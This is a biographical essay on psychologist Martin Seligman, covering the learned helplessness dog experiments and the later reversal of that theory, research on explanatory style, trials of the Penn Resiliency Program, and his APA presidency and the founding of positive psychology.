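# Martin Seligman: a professional biography

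## Training and the learned helplessness experiments of the 1960s

Martin E. P. Seligman, born in Albany, New York, in 1942, is an American psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, where he directs the Positive Psychology Center. In the 1960s he and two fellow graduate students found that dogs that could do nothing to stop a series of electric shocks often made no attempt to escape later ones, even when escape was easy. They called this learned helplessness, and the work established his reputation. Three decades later, as president of the American Psychological Association, he launched positive psychology, the scientific study of what enables people and communities to thrive.

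Seligman's *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists a philosophy degree from Princeton in 1964, with the Philosophy of Mind Prize the same year, and a doctorate in psychology from Penn in 1967. He was an assistant professor at Cornell from 1967 to 1970. According to an encyclopedia.com entry, *Seligman, Martin E. P. 1942–*, he returned to Penn as a visiting associate professor in 1970–71, then became an associate professor in 1972 and a full professor in 1976. The APA gave him an early-career award in 1976 for his work on animal learning. He has stayed at Penn since, and now holds the Zellerbach Family chair there, according to the Positive Psychology Center's *Martin E.P. Seligman*.

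### Behaviourism and Solomon's laboratory

Seligman did his doctoral work in Richard Solomon's animal-learning laboratory. Behaviourists, whose theories of learning were then dominant, aimed to explain behaviour without appeal to beliefs, expectations or any other mental entity. They held that an animal learns responses, which grow stronger when reward or relief closely follows them and weaker when nothing follows.

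Behaviourists found avoidance hard to explain. A dog that jumps a barrier at a warning light, before any shock arrives, will keep doing so even though nothing obvious rewards the jump. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz explain in *From Helplessness to Hope*, a chapter published in 2000, that the absence of shock is not enough of a reward, because shock is also absent while the animal eats, grooms and sleeps. It can be a reward only if the animal expected a shock, and behaviourists wanted to explain behaviour without expectations. Solomon's group addressed this problem with what they called two-process theory. In this theory, the dog comes to fear the light because shock followed it on the early trials. The jump turns off the light, and the drop in fear is the reward.

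Two senior students, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, tried to test the theory. They planned to make dogs afraid of one signal by Pavlovian conditioning, in which a shock follows a signal whatever the animal does. They would then teach the dogs, in another apparatus, to jump at a different signal to avoid shock, and see whether the first signal also made them jump. But the conditioned dogs often failed to learn to avoid shock, and often failed even to escape it once it had started. Leaf and Overmier got around the problem by doing the avoidance training first. Seligman and another graduate student, Steven Maier, thought the dogs' failure to learn might be more interesting than the theory.

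### The experiments of 1967

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding* (1967), Overmier and Seligman began by dropping the warning signal. They strapped each dog into a hammock and gave its hind feet shocks that it could not stop. About 24 hours later, they put the dog in a shuttle box, which had two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could end the shock by jumping over the barrier, or prevent it by jumping before it started. If the dog did not jump, the trial ended after 60 seconds.

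The first experiment used 32 dogs in four groups of eight. In the group that had received no shock in the hammock, one dog never escaped in the shuttle box. Five dogs never escaped in the group given 64 five-second shocks, four in the group given 640 half-second shocks, and three in the group given 64 half-second shocks. The pre-shocked dogs at first ran about and howled like the others, then went quiet and took the shock. Occasionally one jumped and escaped the shock, but it might sit still again on the next trial. They were physically able to jump, since some crossed the barrier between trials.

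One of the two existing explanations for such failures was that the dog had learned some movement or muscle tension in the hammock that eased the shock, and that this habit later interfered with jumping. Overmier and Seligman paralysed eight dogs with the drug curare and shocked them while a machine breathed for them. The next day, three of these dogs never escaped, while all eight dogs that had been paralysed but not shocked did. A paralysed dog could hardly have learned a habit of movement, so the result was strong evidence against this explanation.

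The other explanation was that the dogs had got used to shock. Overmier and Seligman tested this by raising the shuttle-box current from 4.5 to 6.5 milliamps for another eight dogs. These dogs failed on 54 of their 80 trials, compared with 68 for similar dogs at the usual current and 16 for dogs with no earlier shock. The difference between 54 and 68 was not statistically significant, but each group had only eight dogs, and the number that never escaped fell from five to two. The result is therefore weaker evidence against adaptation than the curare test is against learned movements.

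A third experiment varied the delay before testing. Half the dogs tested after 24 hours never escaped, compared with one in eight at 48, 72 and 144 hours, the same proportion as among dogs that had never been in the hammock. Overmier and Seligman suggested that the source of the effect was "a learned 'helplessness'", and proposed varying how much control the dog had over the shock.

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier used three groups of eight dogs, a design now called the three-group or triadic design. Dogs in the escape group could end each of 64 shocks in the hammock by pressing a panel beside the head. "Yoked" dogs got 64 shocks of matched length, but pressing the panel did not end them. The third group got no shocks in the hammock. Seligman and Maier put all three groups in the shuttle box, the first two a day after their shocks.

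| Group | Mean time from signal to crossing | Mean failures in 10 trials | Dogs failing at least 9 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0% |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 75% |
| No earlier shock | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 12.5% |

The 75% figure represents six of eight dogs, and the 12.5% figure represents one of eight. Dogs that had been able to stop the shock did about as well as dogs that had never received it. This rules out adaptation more clearly than using a stronger current could, because the escape group had had just as much chance to get used to shock. A week later, Seligman and Maier retested the six dogs that had failed, and five of them failed on every trial.

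Later accounts describe the matching differently from the original 1967 paper. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, describe the two groups' shocks as identical in number, duration and pattern. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe pairs of animals in which one dog's panel press ended the shock for both. The 1967 experiment did not pair the dogs. Every yoked dog received the same series of shocks, each lasting as long as the escape group's average on that trial, for a total of 226 seconds. The groups therefore had equal average exposure, so a difference in total shock cannot explain the result. Seligman and Maier also dropped two dogs from the escape group for not learning to press the panel, which might have skewed the group toward quicker learners. They tested one of the two in the shuttle box anyway, and it escaped normally.

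Seligman and Maier's second experiment tested whether earlier success at escaping shock would protect a dog from the effects of inescapable shock. Nine dogs had ten trials in the shuttle box, where they could escape, before a session of inescapable shock in the hammock. Back in the shuttle box on the third day, they had a brief setback but then did nearly as well as nine dogs that had received no hammock shock. Nine dogs that received the hammock shock without the first session did much worse, and continued to do worse over 40 trials. Seligman and Maier then tested nine more dogs whose first session in the shuttle box consisted of shocks that jumping did not stop. These dogs were not protected, so familiarity with the box or with shock did not explain the benefit. The protected dogs had also pressed the useless hammock panels more than inexperienced dogs did. Seligman and Maier later called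 this protection immunization.

Groups of eight and nine dogs give only a rough idea of how common the effect was. Maier and Seligman later combined the laboratory's results for 1965 to 1969. Of about 150 dogs given inescapable shock, two thirds became helpless and a third behaved normally, with no intermediate cases. About 5% of several hundred dogs with no earlier shock also failed to learn. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained both sets of exceptions.

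### Contingency and the original theory

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected when the shock ended. To say exactly what such learning would consist of, they needed the idea of contingency, which they took up under the influence of another student in the laboratory, Robert Rescorla. Contingency depends on two conditional probabilities: the probability of an outcome given that the animal makes some response, and the probability of the same outcome given that it does not. Maier and Seligman's 1976 definition says that an animal has control over an outcome if, for some response,

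p(outcome | response) ≠ p(outcome | no response)

An outcome is uncontrollable when the two probabilities are equal for every response the animal makes.

Suppose that when a dog presses a panel, the shock stops within five seconds half the time. If the shock never stops that soon without a press, the probabilities of relief with and without a press are 0.5 and 0, and pressing is worthwhile. If it also stops that soon half the time without a press, both probabilities are 0.5, and pressing is useless. Presses bring relief equally often in the two cases, so an animal that learned only from relief arriving just after a response would keep pressing in both. To tell the cases apart, it has to compare what happens when it presses with what happens when it does nothing.

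In 2023 Baratta and colleagues called this difference foundational because, they said, behaviourism assumed that animals were insensitive to outcomes that occur without a response. Seligman, Maier and Geer had made a milder claim in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968). They granted that conventional theory already allowed animals to be sensitive separately to the probability of an outcome when they respond and its probability when they don't, but added that the animal combines the two into an expectation. This still challenged behaviourism, since an expectation about the effects of one's own actions is very close to a belief.

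In the theory built on this, the expectation removed the incentive to try, since an animal tries to escape partly because it expects trying to bring relief. The expectation also made the animal slower to notice when something did work, which would explain why some dogs jumped successfully once and then went back to sitting still. Seligman and colleagues added that the term learned helplessness did not mean that the dogs felt helpless, though they did not rule that out.

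If the theory was right, forcing a dog to learn that crossing stops the shock should cure its helplessness. Seligman and colleagues tried this on four dogs from the 1967 experiment that were still failing a week after their first test. They removed the barrier, leaving a low divider, opened a window on the far side and called "Here, boy". One dog began to cross, and did so reliably after 20 trials. The other three did not cross, so the experimenters tied leashes round their necks and dragged them over. These dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 forced crossings before they crossed on their own. With the barrier back at full height, all four then escaped or avoided shock on every trial.

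The dogs needed many forced crossings, which fits the idea that they were slow to register that crossing stopped the shock. But the study had only four dogs, and no comparison group that was pulled about while the shock continued, so practice at moving might partly explain their improvement.

According to Maier and colleagues, the theory met great resistance, and critics offered two kinds of alternative explanation. One was that inescapable shock teaches an animal some response that interferes with escape. The other, following work by Jay Weiss, was that the shock uses up norepinephrine, a chemical messenger the brain needs to produce movement. The second was hard to answer because every test of learning had required the animal to move. In 1984 Minor, Jackson and Maier reversed the requirement, so that an animal had to hold still to end the shock. Animals that had earlier received uncontrollable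 shock kept moving and so failed to escape, which sluggishness cannot explain.

Uncontrollable shock also made animals less aggressive, more fearful and less inclined to eat, which a theory about giving up on escape did little to explain. It was also odd that the effect wore off in two days if a dog had learned that its actions made no difference. Seligman and colleagues had proposed that a second bad experience, failing to escape in the shuttle box, made the temporary state last, but this described the pattern more than it explained it. Meanwhile, research moved from dogs to rats, and Seligman turned to helplessness in people and its relation to depression.

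### The ethics of the dog experiments

The experiments caused severe distress by design. A dog that never jumped received 50 seconds of shock on each trial, 500 seconds in a ten-trial session and up to 2,000 seconds in the longest schedule. Seligman and Maier report that one dog died during the yoked treatment and that another was too ill to be tested two days after its shocks. Overmier and Seligman wrote of "severe, pulsating shock" in the shuttle box; by 1976 Maier and Seligman were calling the hammock shocks "moderately painful". Minors's blog essay *Learned helplessness is darker (and less understood) than you think* groups the work with Harry Harlow's separation of infant monkeys from their parents, as products of a decade when research ethics were much looser.

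The papers of 1967 and 1968 do not discuss whether the experiments were justified. The closest passage, in the 1968 paper, expresses the hope that a way of curing passivity in dogs would lead to insights into treating people who passively accept harm. Baratta and colleagues defend the use of shock in later work with rats because an experimenter can start and stop it instantly, so that animals with and without control receive the same shock, which is not possible with restraint or with defeat by another animal. This is a good methodological reason to prefer shock to other stressors, but it leaves open whether the knowledge justified the harm to the animals. Anyone who thinks it did has to rely on benefits to patients that nobody could have promised in 1967.

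### The authors' reversal

Maier returned to the problem in the 1990s using neuroscience, as UofL News' *Steven Maier* recounts, and the results led him and Seligman to reverse their theory. They set out the new view in 2016, and Baratta and colleagues restated it in 2023. In this view, prolonged shock produces passivity without any learning, but an animal can learn that it has control, and this learning prevents the passivity.

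The three-group design could not distinguish between the two explanations, that shock makes dogs passive only if they learn they cannot stop it, or that it makes them passive unless they learn they can. Both predict that yoked dogs will fail and that escape dogs will do as well as unshocked ones. Seligman and Maier naturally looked for the cause in the yoked dogs, the group that behaved strangely, and by their own later account they never considered the second explanation. Overmier did, in a 1991 chapter with Minor and Dess that proposed inverting the traditional view.

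Evidence from rats' brains distinguished between the accounts. In Maier's version of the experiment, a rat can end a shock to its tail by turning a wheel, and this time each yoked rat has a partner whose turns end the shock for both. The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, about a third of which release serotonin. Serotonin from these cells increases fear in one of the regions they reach and inhibits escape in another. Inescapable shock strongly activates the cells. Blocking them prevents the later passivity, and activating them with a drug produces it without any shock.

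The signals that excite the dorsal raphe are equally strong whether or not the rat can stop the shock. When the rat has control, the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, quietens the dorsal raphe. Researchers in Maier's group switched this region off while rats were receiving shocks they could stop. The rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but afterwards they failed to escape in a shuttle box, like rats that had never had control. Activating the region during inescapable shock had the opposite effect, and those rats later escaped well. Protection therefore depended on prefrontal activity during the shock rather than on whether the rat actually had control.

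This accounts for several things the old theory could not. Inescapable shock makes certain serotonin receptors in the dorsal raphe less sensitive for a few days, which is about how long the passivity lasts. The dorsal raphe connects to many parts of the brain, which explains the variety of other symptoms. Immunization involves a lasting change in the prefrontal pathway. Rats that had control over shock in adolescence were still protected 56 days later, and a drug that stops the prefrontal cortex from making new proteins abolishes the protection.

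The behavioural results of 1967 and the definition of control as a relation between two probabilities still stand. Baratta and colleagues think that the circuit involving the prefrontal cortex detects this relation, which, if anything, strengthens the case against a behaviourism without expectations. They have given up the original explanation that the yoked dogs sat still because they had learned that effort was useless. On their new account, the dogs were showing an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, which the dogs in the escape group had learned to suppress.

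The replacement theory also calls for caution. It rests on experiments with rats, mostly male, so extending it to the dogs is an inference. Female rats learn to turn the wheel just as well, but control does not protect them. Baratta and colleagues attribute this to females using a brain circuit for habits instead of the one that tracks contingency. They report that blocking a dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex shifts females to the contingency circuit and lets control protect them. A 2021 commentary, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, welcomed the use of neuroscience to test a psychological theory but judged the evidence for the replacement still insufficient.

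The original account also remains in wide use. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a review from March 2026, says the dogs failed because they had learned that they could not control the shock, then moves directly to the dorsal raphe findings. *Overview of Dr. Martin Seligman's Career in Psychology* (2025), from Seligman's own Positive Psychology Center, likewise says that people who experience uncontrollable events "learn they are helpless".

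## Explanatory style and optimism, 1970s to 1990s

### Helplessness in people

In the early 1970s psychologists began looking for the dogs' passivity in people, usually with loud noise or insoluble puzzles in place of shock. Donald Hiroto, a doctoral student at the University of Portland, ran the experiment that Seligman later treated as typical. He reported it in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (1974). Hiroto divided 96 students equally into three groups. Two groups heard a recorded message that they could do something to stop a loud tone, then heard 30 bursts of it. Pressing a button stopped the tone for one group but did nothing for the other, whose bursts all lasted five seconds. The third group skipped this stage. All the students then sat at a box with a sliding knob, a human version of the dogs' shuttle box. On each of 18 trials a red light came on, followed five seconds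 later by the tone. Sliding the knob to the correct end stopped the light or the tone, and the correct end changed from one trial to the next.

Students whose button had not worked in the first stage later failed to stop the tone on more than half the trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage. However, Hiroto had not matched the groups' exposure to noise. Students with the useless button heard five seconds of tone per trial, while those with the working button heard an average of 1.4 seconds. Both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which Hiroto took as evidence that extra stress did not explain the result, but this was a weaker control than the matched shocks in the dog experiment.

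Hiroto had also used a questionnaire to pick students who leaned strongly towards believing either that their own actions decide what happens to them or that luck does. The believers in luck were slower to stop the tone, whichever group they were in. Among students with the useless button, those who believed in their own control pressed it a median of 21 times, compared with 5.5 for the believers in luck. The students' prior beliefs therefore made a difference, as well as what the experimenter did to them.

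Hiroto then worked with Seligman at Penn to test whether helplessness carries over from one kind of task to another. *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) reported that it did. Students who had heard inescapable noise did badly at anagrams, and students who had worked on unsolvable problems did badly at escaping noise. Students told only to listen to the noise, without trying to stop it, did not become helpless.

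In his book *Helplessness* (1975), Seligman argued that learned helplessness is a model of depression because the two have similar symptoms, causes, prevention and cure. Depressed people, like those with learned helplessness, do little, expect their efforts to fail and feel low. He held that expecting to have no control was enough to cause depression, but that hormones, illness and other things could cause it too.

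Some experiments supported the comparison. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976) found that unsolvable problems made students who were not depressed perform like depressed ones on anagrams. But the laboratory effect is very different from a depressive illness. In *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia*, Song and Vilares (2021) point out that the effect fades within days and that there is little evidence that it includes anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that is a core symptom of depression. They add that some researchers think the procedure is a better model of post-traumatic stress than of depression.

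### The 1978 reformulation

The human experiments also gave results that the original theory could not explain. Many people did not become helpless after uncontrollable events, and in several studies they did better afterwards. The effect spread to new tasks only some of the time. Depressed people often blame themselves for failures that, according to the theory, they believe they cannot affect. Lack of control also does not always make people sad. For example, people do not become depressed because a trust fund pays them $1,000 every month regardless of what they do.

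Seligman revised the theory with Lyn Abramson, also at Penn, and John Teasdale of Oxford. In *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (1978), they proposed that people who find that nothing they do works ask themselves why. Their answer shapes what they expect in future, and this expectation produces the helplessness, as in the original theory. Sadness, they argued, comes from people expecting that something bad will happen or that something they badly want will not.

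To explain self-blame, Abramson and colleagues compared two people. A father whose child is dying of incurable leukaemia concludes that neither he nor anyone else can save the child. A student who fails despite tutors and endless study concludes that he is stupid and that his classmates could pass. Both are helpless, but only the student has a reason to think less of himself. They defined an internal explanation as one that makes the outcome more likely for oneself than for one's peers. The student can therefore believe both that he is the cause of his failure and that he can do nothing about it.

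An explanation in the new theory varies along three dimensions, and each has its own effect:

- An internal cause lowers self-esteem, and an external one does not.
- A stable cause, one that will still be there later, makes helplessness last or come back. An unstable cause makes it short-lived.
- A global cause, one that affects many parts of life, spreads helplessness to new situations. A specific cause confines it to situations like the original one.

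The psychologist Bernard Weiner and his colleagues had already used the first two dimensions to classify explanations of success and failure. Abramson and colleagues added the third. They illustrated the scheme with a student who has done badly on the mathematics part of the US graduate school entrance examination and must take the verbal part an hour later.

| The student's explanation | Verbal test in an hour | Mathematics retake in some months | Self-esteem |
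|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not intelligent" (internal, stable, global) | Helpless | Helpless | Falls |
| "I was exhausted" (internal, unstable, global) | Helpless | Not necessarily helpless | Falls |
| "I have no head for mathematics" (internal, stable, specific) | Not necessarily helpless | Helpless | Falls |
| "Everyone's copy of the test was blurred" (external, unstable, specific) | Not necessarily helpless | Not necessarily helpless | Holds up |

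The first explanation is the most pessimistic and the last the most optimistic. The second shows a weakness in the scheme, since few people think less of themselves for having been tired. Abramson and colleagues partly acknowledged this when they suggested that guilt and self-blame depend on whether the person could have controlled the cause. Controllability would be a fourth dimension, but they did not develop the idea.

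Abramson and colleagues acknowledged in 1978 that they had fitted the theory to existing results and that nobody had yet tested it. The few experiments that had manipulated people's explanations had mixed results. In one, by Tennen and Eller, students failed at unsolvable problems that the experimenters had labelled either easy or hard. Those who failed at "easy" problems then did badly at anagrams, while those who failed at "hard" ones did better than usual. Two other experiments found no loss of performance whatever explanation the students received, but the usual helplessness procedure also failed to produce a loss in those experiments. In 1976 Klein and colleagues had concluded from an experiment that failure causes helplessness when it lowers people's belief in their own competence. Abramson and colleagues cited the same experiment for the opposite point, that students who were not depressed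 did badly whether they blamed themselves or the problems.

The revision also made the theory less dependent on the animal research. Abramson and colleagues said they did not know whether any of the revision applied to animals, which presumably do not try to explain their failures. Seligman and Maier's later reversal of their conclusions about the dogs therefore does not directly refute the theory of how people explain misfortune.

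### Measuring explanatory style

If people have a habitual way of explaining bad events, it should be possible to identify those at risk of depression before they become depressed. Seligman pursued this idea with Christopher Peterson, who remained a collaborator for decades. In *Causal Explanations as a Risk Factor for Depression*, Peterson and Seligman (1984) called this habit explanatory style. They compared it to smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer, since it makes depression more likely when something bad happens but is not enough to cause it on its own.

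Their Attributional Style Questionnaire describes six good and six bad events, such as a date that goes badly. The respondent imagines each event, writes down its main cause, and rates that cause from 1 to 7 on each of the three dimensions. The separate scales were not very reliable, so Peterson and Seligman usually combined them into one score for bad events and another for good events. The bad-event score was fairly steady, with a correlation of 0.64 between two tests five weeks apart. They also wrote a version for children, who choose between two ready-made explanations for each event.

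The other method analyzes texts, including those by people who never completed a questionnaire. A researcher goes through a diary, letter or interview and copies out each bad event for which the person gives a cause. Judges who know nothing else about the person then rate each cause on the same 7-point scales. One woman in the sample wrote of a break-up, "I guess I'm just no good at relationships". The four judges rated this cause as highly internal and stable but fairly specific, since it concerned only relationships.

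The judges who coded the texts agreed closely with one another, but among 66 adults assessed by both methods, the combined scores from the text coding and the questionnaire correlated at only 0.30. The two methods evidently overlap in what they measure, but a result from one may not hold for the other.

On both measures, people with a more pessimistic style tended to have more symptoms of depression. The correlation was 0.48 among 143 Penn students who answered the questionnaire and 0.51 among 96 schoolchildren. Thirty patients in hospital with depression scored 4.88 on average for bad events, compared with 4.00 for medical and surgical patients and 3.87 for patients with schizophrenia, so the style was not simply a sign of being ill or in hospital. But depression could also make people pessimistic. To show that the style comes first, researchers had to measure it and then track later symptoms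 of depression.

### Insurance agents and Harvard graduates

Life insurance agents face constant refusals, which made them good subjects for testing explanatory style. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Seligman got the idea while hanging up on an agent, and approached Metropolitan Life, where about half of new agents quit within a year. He and Peter Schulman published two studies in 1986. In the first, of 94 experienced agents, those with a more optimistic style had sold more insurance. Success might simply have made them more optimistic, so for the second study Seligman and Schulman gave the questionnaire to 103 new agents and followed them for a year. Agents in the more optimistic half stayed at twice the rate of the others and sold more.

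In *Pessimistic explanatory style is a risk factor for physical illness* (1988), Peterson, Seligman and Vaillant used questionnaires that 99 men from the Harvard classes of 1942 to 1944 had filled in at age 25. They coded the men's explanations of bad events and compared them with the results of physicians' examinations from age 30 to 60. Men with a pessimistic style at 25 were in worse health from 45 to 60, even after the researchers allowed for physical and mental health at 25.

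A later study, *Catastrophizing and Untimely Death* (1998), suggests that behaviour is part of the reason. Researchers coded answers that people in another long-running project had written in 1936 and 1940. Those who gave global causes for bad events were more likely to have died by 1991, especially if they were men, and the link was particularly strong for accidental and violent deaths. Pessimism might lead to accidents by making people less careful, but it can hardly cause them through the immune system.

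None of these studies changed anyone's explanatory style, so they cannot show that changing it would improve sales or health. Controlling for health at 25 accounts only for what the examinations at that age detected. A man's explanations may also be accurate. Someone with a chronic family problem or very little money will reasonably name lasting and far-reaching causes for his troubles, and the same circumstances may later damage his health. Peterson and Seligman accepted that reality partly determines explanations. The samples were also narrow, and Harvard men of the 1940s are not representative of people in general.

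### Beck and *Learned Optimism*

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck, also at Penn, had already developed a method of changing people's explanations. In his cognitive therapy, patients learn to notice their gloomy thoughts and test them against the evidence. Beck had argued in 1967 that people prone to depression make errors of logic, as when a student takes one poor performance in class as final proof of stupidity. Abramson and colleagues recast this error as an internal, stable and global explanation. They also cited a 1977 trial in which Beck's group found cognitive therapy more effective than antidepressant medication.

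Abramson and colleagues listed four approaches to treatment. The first was to change the person's circumstances, for instance by finding them a job, better housing or childcare. The next two were to help people care less about what they cannot have and to teach them skills that give them real control. The last was to change unrealistic explanations. Seligman's popular book *Learned Optimism* (1991) concentrates on explanations, which a reader can work on alone.

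Its central technique extends a scheme from the therapist Albert Ellis, in which an adversity leads to a belief and the belief to a consequence. Suppose a student fails an examination (the adversity), thinks "I'm stupid" (the belief) and stops studying (the consequence). Readers first keep a diary of such sequences for a couple of days to see that the belief, and not the event alone, leads them to give up. They then dispute the belief as they would an accusation from someone else. The student might recall passing other examinations, consider that he started revising too late, and ask whether one failure rules out a degree. If the argument succeeds, he should feel able to act again, a final step that Seligman called energization.

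Disputation depends on evidence, unlike repeating cheerful phrases. It also has limits, because sometimes the pessimistic explanation is right. The Positive Psychology Center describes Seligman's aim as "flexible optimism", which allows pessimism when circumstances call for it.

### The Penn Resiliency Program

Seligman's group first developed a course for children based on the same ideas in 1990, and it later became the basis for training in the US Army. Jane Gillham, Karen Reivich and Lisa Jaycox wrote the course, which teaches groups of children aged about 10 to 14 to question pessimistic explanations and to solve problems with other people. A reviewer for The Mental Elf, a website on mental health research, notes that the course was also the basis for Seligman's book for parents, *The Optimistic Child* (1995).

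Trials of the course set out to change how children explain events, so they can test whether explanatory style has an effect, which the studies of agents and graduates could not. In the first trial, children who took the course had fewer symptoms of depression for two years afterwards. Later results varied. Cardemil, Reivich and Seligman (2002), in *The Prevention of Depressive Symptoms in Low Income Minority Children*, reported a clear benefit for Latino children up to six months after the course but no clear effect for African American children.

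Brunwasser, Gillham and Kim (2009), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Penn Resiliency Program's Effect on Depressive Symptoms*, combined 17 controlled evaluations of the course, with 2,498 young people in total. Those who took the course had fewer symptoms than those who received nothing, both immediately afterwards and up to a year later. The differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.21 standard deviations. By the review's conversion formula, a randomly chosen child from the course would have a 53% to 56% chance of having fewer symptoms than one from the comparison group (50% would mean no effect). The few studies that compared the course with another activity gave no evidence that it was better, so some of the benefit may come from time in a group with an attentive adult. Gillham is one of the course's authors, but the review included unpublished studies and reported these limits.

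*Where to Go from Here?* (2015), a wider meta-analysis of depression prevention for young people, also found that symptoms and diagnosed depression fell across 10 studies of the Penn course and its offshoots. The results varied widely between studies, and the reviewers could not fully explain why.

The most damaging review came a year later. In *The effectiveness of the Penn Resiliency Programme (PRP) and its adapted versions*, Bastounis, Callaghan and colleagues (2016) reviewed only published randomised trials in which whole classes or year groups took the course, whatever the pupils' risk of depression. Across nine trials from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, they found no evidence that the course reduced depression or anxiety or improved explanatory style, and they advised against introducing it on a large scale. If the course did not change how children explained events,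 these trials provide little evidence about whether such a change would prevent depression. They do provide strong evidence against using the course for every child in a school.

Similar courses have not done much better since. *Effectiveness of resilience-based interventions to promote mental well-being among secondary school children*, a systematic review from March 2026, included 12 studies that found no statistically significant short-term effect on depressive symptoms and three that found a benefit. One of the three successful courses included circuit training, and the other two used positive psychology, one of them alongside a form of behavioural therapy. Counting significant results is a crude method because small studies easily miss small effects, but these results give little support to teaching resilience to everyone to prevent depression.

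The developers' main reply is that much depends on who teaches the course. In *The Penn Resilience Program for Middle School Students*, the Positive Psychology Center attributes the uneven results at least partly to differences in the leaders' training, and recommends that organisations have the Penn team train their leaders. The explanation is plausible, though the Center provides the training it recommends. Brunwasser and colleagues found significant benefits at one or more follow-ups both when researchers led the groups and when school or community staff did, but had too little data to compare the two properly. If the reply is correct, the course is less valuable for public health, because a course for every school has to work when existing teachers teach it.

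A second possibility is that the course helps mainly children who already have some symptoms, since the others have little room to improve in the short term. In a 2006 trial, Gillham and colleagues found that the course reduced diagnoses of depression or anxiety among children who began with raised symptoms but not among the rest. But the 2009 meta-analysis found benefits in both groups, so it is unclear how much targeting children with symptoms would help.

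## The APA presidency and the founding of positive psychology, 1996 to 2011

### The election and the 1998 term

Members of the American Psychological Association elected Seligman president in 1996, and he served in 1998. *Seligman elected president of American Psychological Assoc* (1996), an article in Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, reported that he received 9,694 votes and won by the largest margin in the Association's history. Later biographies word the claim differently. The website Happiness and Well-Being credits him with the "largest vote in modern history", which is not the same as the largest margin. Neither the article nor the website gives a source.

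A big win is plausible. *Suinn for APA President* (Hall, 1996), an email supporting another candidate, mentions that Suinn had lost the previous year's election by 36 votes out of 15,000. If turnout was similar in 1996, Seligman received nearly two thirds of the votes. But APA voters rank the candidates, so his total may include votes transferred from lower-placed candidates. The ballots released through PrefLib's *APA Election Data (00028)* (2017) start in 1998, too late to settle the matter. The claim of a record win therefore rests on a student newspaper and on biographies that give no source for it.

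It is also unclear how far Seligman had positive psychology in mind when he ran. In September 1996 he told the student newspaper that he was concerned about managed care (the system by which US health insurers control costs), low research funding, and the split between scientists and practitioners. In *Martin Seligman's Journey From Learned Helplessness to Learned Happiness*, a profile for Penn's alumni magazine, Hirtz reports that Seligman had been urging psychologists to promote mental health since he began campaigning in 1995. Seligman's own account fits the newspaper report better. He wrote in *The President's Address* that he had run because he thought he had a mission, though he did not know what it was.

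Managed care made clinicians more willing to listen to him. He estimated that the real income of psychologists who treated patients had fallen by as much as 25% in five years, as insurers covered less treatment. He told Hirtz that he had met little criticism from clinicians because "I'm giving them a way out". If psychologists could prevent illness and build strengths, they would have work that did not depend on insurers paying for treatment. He appointed a task force on prevention. He also persuaded the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main US funder of research on mental illness, to pay for large studies of whether psychotherapy works, which he expected to cost about $20 million.

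His other main initiative was a task force on ethnic conflict, set up with Peter Suedfeld, president of the Canadian Psychological Association. It aimed to train psychologists to understand, predict and help prevent ethnic violence, and to help communities recover from it. The Mellon Foundation, NIMH and private donors pledged more than $2 million, and Penn housed a research centre on the subject. Positive psychology, however, occupied him for the next decade.

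### The case for a positive psychology

Seligman based his argument on a history of the profession. Before the Second World War, he wrote, psychologists had three missions: to cure mental illness, to make everyone's life more productive and fulfilling, and to nurture talent. After the war, practitioners found they could earn a living treating mental illness for the Veterans Administration, the US agency that cares for former soldiers, and academics found they could get grants to study it from the new National Institute of Mental Health. He counted at least 14 disorders that had become treatable as a result, but he argued that psychologists had largely forgotten their other two missions.

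Seligman and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi restated the case in *Positive Psychology* (2000), the introduction to a special issue of *American Psychologist*, the APA's journal. Csikszentmihalyi was known for studying flow, the state of being fully absorbed in a challenging activity. He traced his interest to wartime Europe, where he had seen confident adults fall apart when they lost their jobs and status, while a few kept their integrity. Seligman described shouting at his five-year-old daughter for playing while he weeded the garden. She replied that if she could give up whining, he could give up being a grouch. He concluded that raising children means building on their strengths more than correcting their faults, and that the same was true of psychology. His optimism research had already pointed him this way, though he told Hirtz that he had thought he was studying pessimism until a literary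 agent suggested the title *Learned Optimism*.

The two psychologists divided the new field into three levels. The first was experience, such as contentment about the past, happiness in the present and hope for the future. The second was personal traits, such as courage, wisdom and the capacity for love. The third was the institutions and civic virtues that make people better citizens. They also expected the field to improve mental health, since they thought strengths such as optimism and perseverance protect people against illness.

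The historical argument plausibly attributes the profession's turn towards illness to money, but it overstates how little psychologists knew about living well. Seligman and Csikszentmihalyi wrote that psychologists had "scant knowledge of what makes life worth living", yet they introduced articles on well-being, optimism, happiness and self-determination by saying that researchers had studied these topics extensively for three decades. The founders of positive psychology were bringing together existing work and asking for much more of it.

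In his presidential address, Seligman also cited serious depression, which he claimed was more than ten times as common among Americans as it had been four decades earlier, although the country had never been richer. If bad events caused depression, he reasoned, young Americans should have been very happy. This does not follow, because national income is a poor measure of how often people face divorce, loneliness or violence. Nor would a rise in depression show that building strengths prevents it. Testing that required trials, and the later school trials of the Penn Resiliency Program gave disappointing results.

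### Money, meetings and institutions

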